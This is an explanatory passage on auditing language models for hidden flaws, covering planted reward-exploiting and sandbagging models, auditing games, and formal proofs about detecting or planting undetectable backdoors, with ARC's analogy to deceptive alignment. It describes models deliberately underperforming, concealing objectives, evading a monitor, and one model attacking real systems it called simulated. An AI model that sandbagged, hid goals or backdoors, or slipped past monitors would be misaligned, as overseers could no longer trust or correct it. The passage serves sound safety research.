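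The team then examined the copy with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited biases with nothing obvious in common, including unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. It also responded to the documents that had taught the model about the biases.

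Training the model not to confess had therefore left a sign of the flaw in its activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor, because they ran no auditing game on the copy. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text.

Testers therefore have to establish the inequality separately for each auditing method. *The Model Organism Lottery* similarly found that rankings of training methods by difficulty rarely carried over from one tool to another. If a developer adds a probe to an audit that previously relied on questioning, the cases that were hard for questioning may be easy for the probe.

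Natural cases can also be hard without anyone trying to make them so. During the unauthorised intrusions that Anthropic investigated in 2026, one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, although nobody had trained that model to mislead the monitor. A planted model that escaped the same monitor half the time would have been easier to catch, even though it would have looked like a demanding test.

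### A search finds a lower bound

Testers who build hard cases are searching the worst-case class for models that the method misses. Let m_max be the method's highest miss rate on any model in that class, and m_found the highest miss rate among the models the testers built. Then

m_found ≤ m_max.

The search gives a lower bound on the worst miss rate, but a guarantee needs an upper bound, a number U for which m_max ≤ U can be proved. More searching can raise m_found, but it can't show how much worse the remaining models are unless it covers the whole class. If the worst model found escapes the audit in 40% of runs, the true worst case could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If no model found ever escapes, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any miss rate.

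If the limits on computation are generous enough, the worst-case class includes models produced by ordinary training, so the highest miss rate on natural flaws, m_natural, is also at most m_max. The argument from a harder case needs m_natural ≤ m_found, which doesn't follow from both rates being at most m_max.

The best reason to expect this is that people trying to hide a flaw should usually hide it better than a process with no such aim. That is plausible for many accidental flaws, such as a habit of flattery. It is less plausible if training favours concealment, as it might if a developer kept penalising the flaws it detected and left the others in place. It is less plausible still for a future model that deliberately hides its goals, because such a model could respond to the audit as it happens. A red team, which plays the attacker, may also have far less computation than the developer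 used to train the original model.

Even the lower bound is easy to overstate. Suppose a red team builds 100 models, the audit has a 30% chance of missing each one on any run, and the testers run it 16 times on each model. There is a 93% chance that the audit will miss at least one model in nine or more runs. The testers would then report a worst miss rate of at least 56%, when the true figure is 30%. They can avoid this error by running the audit again on the model they selected and counting only the new runs.

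### When a failed search is good evidence

A search that finds no way to defeat a method can still be evidence for it, as it is for ciphers. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the searchers were to find a weakness if one existed. Contests that offer prizes for breaking a product can be poor evidence by this measure, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) illustrates with the cipher FEAL. In the mid-1980s, its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decrypt it. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke the algorithm in other ways.

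His objections to such contests apply to audits too. A failed attempt to build a model that escapes an audit is more informative when it meets these conditions:

- The builders know the method in full, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Schneier lists several secret systems that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked, some after years of wide use.
- The builders start after the testers have fixed the method, so the testers can't adjust it to suit the cases.
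- The builders gain by breaking the method. Schneier calculated that a $10,000 prize would pay a competent analyst for only two weeks. A laboratory's own staff might also prefer to see its audit succeed.
- Several groups work independently. Schneier asks whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have really done 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all have tried the same things.
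- The builders report their budget, including their hours, their computation and the number of models they tried. Without these figures, readers can't tell a thorough search from a brief one.

The rules should also reward partial results. Schneier's own team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish, whatever form the criticism took. Similarly, a builder who halves an audit's detection rate should get credit even if the audit still catches the model in some runs.

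Builders need to adapt to the method because defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. Even a search that meets all five conditions shows only that builders with a certain amount of knowledge, time and computation didn't find a weakness. Another team with a new idea might find one with less of all three.

### Anthropic's blind auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which four teams of auditors investigated its reward-pleasing model. The teams did not know how the red team had trained the model, and they had different levels of access to it and its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the underlying cause and the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

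Three teams gave the correct answer. The fourth, the only one without access to the training data, failed. The successful teams' breakthrough was finding a very small part of that data that described the errors of reward models. The best-performing team found it after one researcher spent 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic later discovered that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt brought up the relevant documents equally well.

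The game shows that auditors can uncover an objective that a model has learned not to admit. It is weaker evidence that they need the training data, because only one team lacked it. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. The game also gives no false-alarm rate, because the teams had no sound model to examine.

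The success also does not show that auditors would find natural flaws, because we cannot assume that natural flaws are easier to find. Anthropic's researchers had made the model hard to question, but its training data contained documents that explained the flaw. They caution that a real model's flaw may not be explained by a small part of its data. For auditors who search training data, this planted case was probably easier than many natural ones.

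### The UK sandbagging game

Auditors did much worse in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a blue team, playing the auditor, could identify models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability. The red and blue teams each had three or four people.

For the main game, the red team built five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when the prompt contained a secret password, which proved that it had an ability it wasn't otherwise using. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from. The red team could also give any model harmless oddities to attract false accusations, so auditors couldn't win just by noticing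 that someone had altered a model.

To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

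| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, its report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed".

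This refutes the claim that a team with these methods and this much time can reliably identify sandbagging, but it gives little evidence about how often such a team would fail. About 19% of the time, someone classifying the five models by coin toss would do as badly as the blue team did in the first phase, or worse. Taylor and colleagues accept that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

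The practice game shows how much the builders' effort can matter. The red team made only a token attempt to win, and the blue team's methods mostly worked, although one of the two sandbaggers went undetected. The blue team had 40 person-hours and no probes. In the first phase of the main game it had four times as long and could use probes, but it did far worse. Its membership had also changed, which may explain part of the difference. A benchmark made only of the practice models would have made the same kinds of method look much better.

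Which of the two sandbaggers was harder to catch also changed between phases. The blue team caught Oak and missed Cedar in the first phase, then caught Cedar and missed Oak in the second, when it could train the models. Lack of time partly explains why the team missed Oak, because the team never trained Oak on the task where it sandbagged. Later analysis indicates that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

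The method also affects whether these models were harder to catch than natural sandbaggers would be. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, note that the red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't have to reason about it. A natural sandbagger would probably have to work out when and how to underperform, and an auditor might catch it by reading that reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* agrees that such reasoning could make genuinely deceptive models easier to detect. But Taylor and Bloom think fine-tuning may have made the planted models unusually easy for probes to detect, and that password-locked models may reveal their hidden abilities unusually easily.

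These differences limit what the game can show about natural sandbagging. Reading transcripts failed in the game, but it might work better on natural cases because the game's models may have been unusually hard to catch this way. Training restored hidden abilities, though the models may have been unusually responsive to it, and it might work less well on natural cases. The failures apply more directly to a malicious developer, who could also train a model to underperform.

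Training gave the clearest positive result. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on it. This worked less well for detecting sandbagging, because benign models sometimes improved too. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of ability could train every model this way before testing it, without first identifying the sandbaggers.

However, the researchers decided to let the blue team train the models only after seeing the results of the first phase, when the red team had already built them. The success therefore doesn't show how well training would work against a red team that expected it. The rules also barred the red team from optimising its models against tools that read activations. This restriction made the task easier for those tools, so their failures are more telling and their successes less so. Taylor and colleagues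 call for more work on whether training can restore hidden abilities in models that resist it.

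## Detecting backdoors as a game against every attacker

Putting an upper bound on an audit's worst miss rate requires a proof that covers every attacker; a red team's search can't provide one. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the flaw, which backdoors have. A backdoored model gives a different answer from a clean model on a trigger and agrees with it almost everywhere else. Researchers can therefore treat backdoor detection as a security game. They have proved that a defender can beat every attacker for some kinds of model, and that no efficient defender can for others.

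### The moves of the game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define such a game. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. The models in their game are functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. The rules specify a class of functions, such as all decision trees below a certain size, and a small tolerance ε. The game then has five steps:

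1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
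5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the altered one. If the attacker's altered function breaks the rules, the defender wins automatically on tails. The defender sees the function's full description as well as its answers, and can draw more inputs from the distribution.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy in advance. The order of quantifiers is the same as in the game for encryption.

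This defender works like a monitor that checks each input as it reaches a deployed model. An auditor who examines a model before release has a harder task, because nobody gives the auditor the trigger.

### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, label either one clean, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function had been labeled clean.

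Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. Suppose every n-bit string is equally likely as an input. The attacker picks two random strings, a and b. Its clean function returns 1 only on a, its altered function returns 1 only on b, and its trigger is a, so it has in effect removed a backdoor from the clean function instead of adding one. On heads, the defender receives the clean function and a random input. On tails, it receives the altered function and the trigger. Either way, it sees the indicator function of one random string, with another random string as the input, so even with unlimited computing power it can't do noticeably better than a coin toss.

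The same trick works with a random trigger if the attacker sees it before choosing f, because the attacker can then let a be the trigger. The rules prevent this by making the attacker commit to f first. The trigger is then almost certainly a string on which f returns 0. The altered function must return 1 there, so it must be the indicator function of the trigger. The defender can therefore reject whenever the given function returns 1 on the given input. This strategy fails only if a random draw hits the one string on which f returns 1, which has probability 1/2^n.

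### How VC dimension decides the game

When the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s matches some function in the class. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

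Indicator functions can give any single string either label, but none of them labels two strings 1, so their VC dimension is 1. The linear functions from the linearity test, which XOR a fixed subset of the n input bits, have VC dimension n. They shatter the n strings that contain a single 1, because each string's label depends only on whether the subset includes the position of its 1. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

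Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can guarantee is between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below 1/2, since the defender can always guess. The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε is of smaller order than 1/d, meaning that dε tends to zero. If d is 100 and the attacker may change one answer in a million, the best defender wins at least 99.85% of games, but can't guarantee more than about 99.995%.

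The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last one all the remaining probability. It chooses a clean function that labels those d − 1 inputs at random. If the trigger falls among them, the attacker flips only the trigger's label, which is possible because the class contains a function for every labelling of the set. The defender sees random labels with or without the flip, so it can only guess. The trigger falls among these d − 1 inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and when it does, the defender loses half the time.

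The lower limit comes from a defender who tries to work out what the clean function would have answered:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion.
2. From those labelled examples alone, predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat many times with fresh examples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer.

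If the function is the altered one, each example has at most an ε chance of being an input on which f and f* disagree. A batch of this size therefore has at most a one-in-five chance of containing such an input. If it contains none, its labels are the same as those the clean function would give.

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a prediction method whose error rate on a new random input is at most d/m after m − 1 examples, which here is at most 5dε. The bound applies to the trigger because the referee drew it at random after the attacker committed to f. With enough rounds of voting, the contaminated batches are almost certain to contribute less than a quarter of the votes. The remaining risk is that the prediction method does badly, and adding up the cases gives 15dε.

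Christiano and colleagues explain the result intuitively. An attacker who may change so few answers has to choose a very strange function, and a function learned from a sample of its answers will be more normal. If the two functions disagree on the suspect input, that input is probably the trigger.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in that proof can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders that run in polynomial time. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below a threshold that shrinks no faster than polynomially as n and the confidence grow.

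Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. "Learnable" is used here in Leslie Valiant's 1984 sense, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation to it. The defender can use this algorithm to make the predictions and take a vote as before.

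The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot make any permitted alteration and the defender can accept every time.

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates that ARC considers essentially as expressive as neural networks. Under two cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can win noticeably more than half its games on these circuits against every attacker, even when the attacker changes the answer on only one of the 2^n inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because d grows only polynomially while ε is 2^−n.

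One assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such an obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits behave the same, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

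The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at the trigger. The punctured key gives the right answer on every other input, but the answer at the trigger looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only that key. The altered function is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for the trigger.

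The proof that the defender can't tell these functions apart uses a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like the clean function, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can distinguish the two. It differs from the altered function only in the stored answer, and nobody with only the punctured key can tell whether that answer is right. An efficient defender who could distinguish the clean function from the altered one would therefore break one of the assumptions.

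Small decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the tree has at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in n, and all inputs are equally likely. The defender evaluates the tree once and counts the different bits it asked about on the way to the leaf. It rejects if this depth is so large that

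2^−depth ≤ δ/s.

For a tree with up to 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the defender rejects inputs whose path tests 17 or more different bits.

The trigger is unlikely to reach such a deep leaf in the clean tree, because a random input reaches each one with probability at most δ/s, and there are at most s of them, for a total probability of at most δ. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both the clean and altered trees, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. That would break the limit on ε, which the theorem sets below δ²/s². So when the trigger's leaf is shallow in the clean tree, it must be deep in the altered tree, and the defender catches it.

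This strategy draws no samples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function reaches its answer. They also describe an obstacle to extending it. For Boolean formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive a combination of inputs they would rarely receive by chance. But Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so no gate would look unusual. A defender might need to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

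### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies the auditor's harder task of judging a model without being shown a trigger. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval. The paper proves two main theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

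- **Testing by queries.** If one-way functions exist, an attacker can backdoor the output of any training procedure so that no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor by querying the model. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.
- **Reading the weights.** If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect even with the complete weights and training data. This theorem covers models trained by a method called Random Fourier Features. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers.

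The theorem about queries covers every training procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from an auditor who reads the weights. The theorem about weights covers a small one-hidden-layer network whose first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another one-hidden-layer network under a different assumption. Neither network resembles a modern language model. Anyone who sees one triggered input alongside the original can work out the key to the backdoor hidden in the weights. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training, whereas the backdoor that only resists queries can survive any amount of standard gradient-based training.

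These theorems limit what any test suite can certify. A test suite is an algorithm that queries a model and then either flags or passes it. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, the suite must flag both at almost the same rate, so

miss rate = 1 − false-alarm rate,

up to a negligible difference. For example, a suite that flags 5% of clean models will miss about 95% of these backdoored ones. The auditor would do as well by ignoring the models and flagging 5% of them at random. Adding more tests doesn't help while the suite remains efficient, and neither does adapting each test to earlier answers. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient suite of queries, whatever its size, can certify an unrestricted class of models. A suite that has caught a thousand simpler planted backdoors is no exception.

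The conclusion depends on the class being unrestricted, so a developer can try to restrict it by controlling how the model is trained. A client could demand proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this option but note that producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. The option is also less suitable when the provider supplies expertise rather than only computing power, because the client has to know which procedure to ask for.

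### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor that nobody can detect to washing hands. People wash off germs without first checking whether any are there, and a user might remove a backdoor in the same way.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors had already proposed one way to do it: run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that needs a larger change. An attacker targeting a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

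The 2024 method avoids this by querying the model far from the suspect input. It uses the idea behind random self-reducibility, which recovers the right answer at one point from answers at random points. Each query looks like an ordinary input, and the attacker can't corrupt the model's answers on many ordinary inputs without making it visibly inaccurate. The method then combines the answers using a known pattern in the true answers.

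Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works in two settings. If the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, a procedure can clean the model's answers one input at a time. If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a procedure can produce an entire clean model. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits. In both settings, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The user has to make assumptions about the true answers, but the only assumptions needed about the model are ones the user can check directly, such as its accuracy.

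In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random. Here the attacker chooses the input instead, and the distribution comes from nature. The goal also differs, because in the 2024 setting the cleaned answers must be accurate on average and free of the attacker's influence, but they don't have to match the outputs of a particular clean function.

The main limitation is that the method assumes the true answers follow a known pattern, such as a low-degree polynomial. Good replies to open-ended requests have no comparable known pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could help with real models.

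*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies a related question, in which the defender trains the model honestly and the attacker supplies only the inputs. The attacker wins if the defender gets most of the answers wrong and can't tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones. The paper proves that, for any classification task the defender can learn with limited resources, at least one side can win if it has roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. Either a single attack beats every defender with that much less computation, or a single published model, with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, withstands every attacker with that much less.

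By contrast, under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many acceptable answers on which every published model below a certain size is vulnerable to attack, but a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist. Their result doesn't concern planted backdoors, but like the game with a known trigger, it shows that a defender who can wait for the input may succeed where checking or fixing the model beforehand can't.

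### ARC's analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is in training, and behaves uncooperatively when it sees signs that it isn't. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, co-author Hilton (2024) says that current alignment techniques are good at improving average performance but don't give good worst-case guarantees.

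In the analogy, f is a reliably cooperative model, f* is a deceptive model, and the trigger is an input that convinces f* that it is no longer in training. The training process takes the place of a human attacker. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without restrictions always wins, and that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

The theorem about VC dimension seems encouraging at first. If the deceptive model differed from the cooperative one on more than about 1/d of training inputs, ordinary training would probably correct the difference. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small ε, and a defender with unlimited computation could detect its triggers.

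ARC doubts that the winning strategy would carry over to deceptive models. The strategy relearns the function from samples that are unlikely to include the random trigger, but a deceptive model's triggers depend on its reasoning about whether it is in training. Training new models on a deceptive model's answers may also recreate whatever made the original deceptive. ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences, because a model's reasoning that it has left training might leave a recognisable sign.

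ARC also considers the theorem about circuits relevant, although it thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so they are obfuscated in an informal sense. However, developers can observe the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger. ARC concludes that detection may be feasible even in the worst case if the defender can use information about how the model was trained. It suggests new versions of the game that would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, limit how much computation the attacker can use, or require the clean function to be learned from data.

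### Whether training could hide a backdoor this well

The strongest reason to discount the impossibility theorems is that their attackers do things that training may never do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes this objection precise for one common kind of attack, poisoning, in which the attacker influences the model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker labels the examples that satisfy a secret rule so that the model learns to misbehave on any input that satisfies it.

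Kaneko points out that when a training run installs the rule in a model, the model learns the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the run and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's. So such a defender can reconstruct any rule that the attacker can install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not recover. The argument doesn't cover the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because their attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training.

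This makes cryptographic backdoors less likely to come from poisoned labels, but it doesn't give auditors a way to find ordinary ones, because the defender needs correctly labelled examples of the trigger and someone auditing a model for an unknown flaw has none. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. Natural flaws don't have to come from labels that follow a fixed rule, so the theorem doesn't show that they are easy to find.

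### Misalignment has no agreed winning condition

The game also depends on having a clean function f to compare with. A backdoor is a small difference from f, so a flaw that appears everywhere doesn't count as one. If f is candid and f* flatters every user, the two differ on far more than a share ε of inputs, which breaks the attacker's rules, and the defender wins automatically. If f itself flatters everyone, the defender wins by accepting it. For a flaw that arose in ordinary training, there may be no clean version of the model.

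The referee in the backdoor game can decide who won because the referee tossed the coin and knows which pair the defender received. Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding whether a model is misaligned. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether Claude Mythos 5 was deceptive, reckless or mistaken when it attacked real systems that it described as simulated. Without a rule for such cases, an attacker's advantage is undefined, so nobody can state a theorem about every attacker.

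Developers could define games for narrower flaws that a program can check for, such as an agent connecting to a computer that isn't on an approved list. A proof about such a game would cover every attacker who tried to cause a forbidden connection. It would not cover a model that did the same harm through approved computers.
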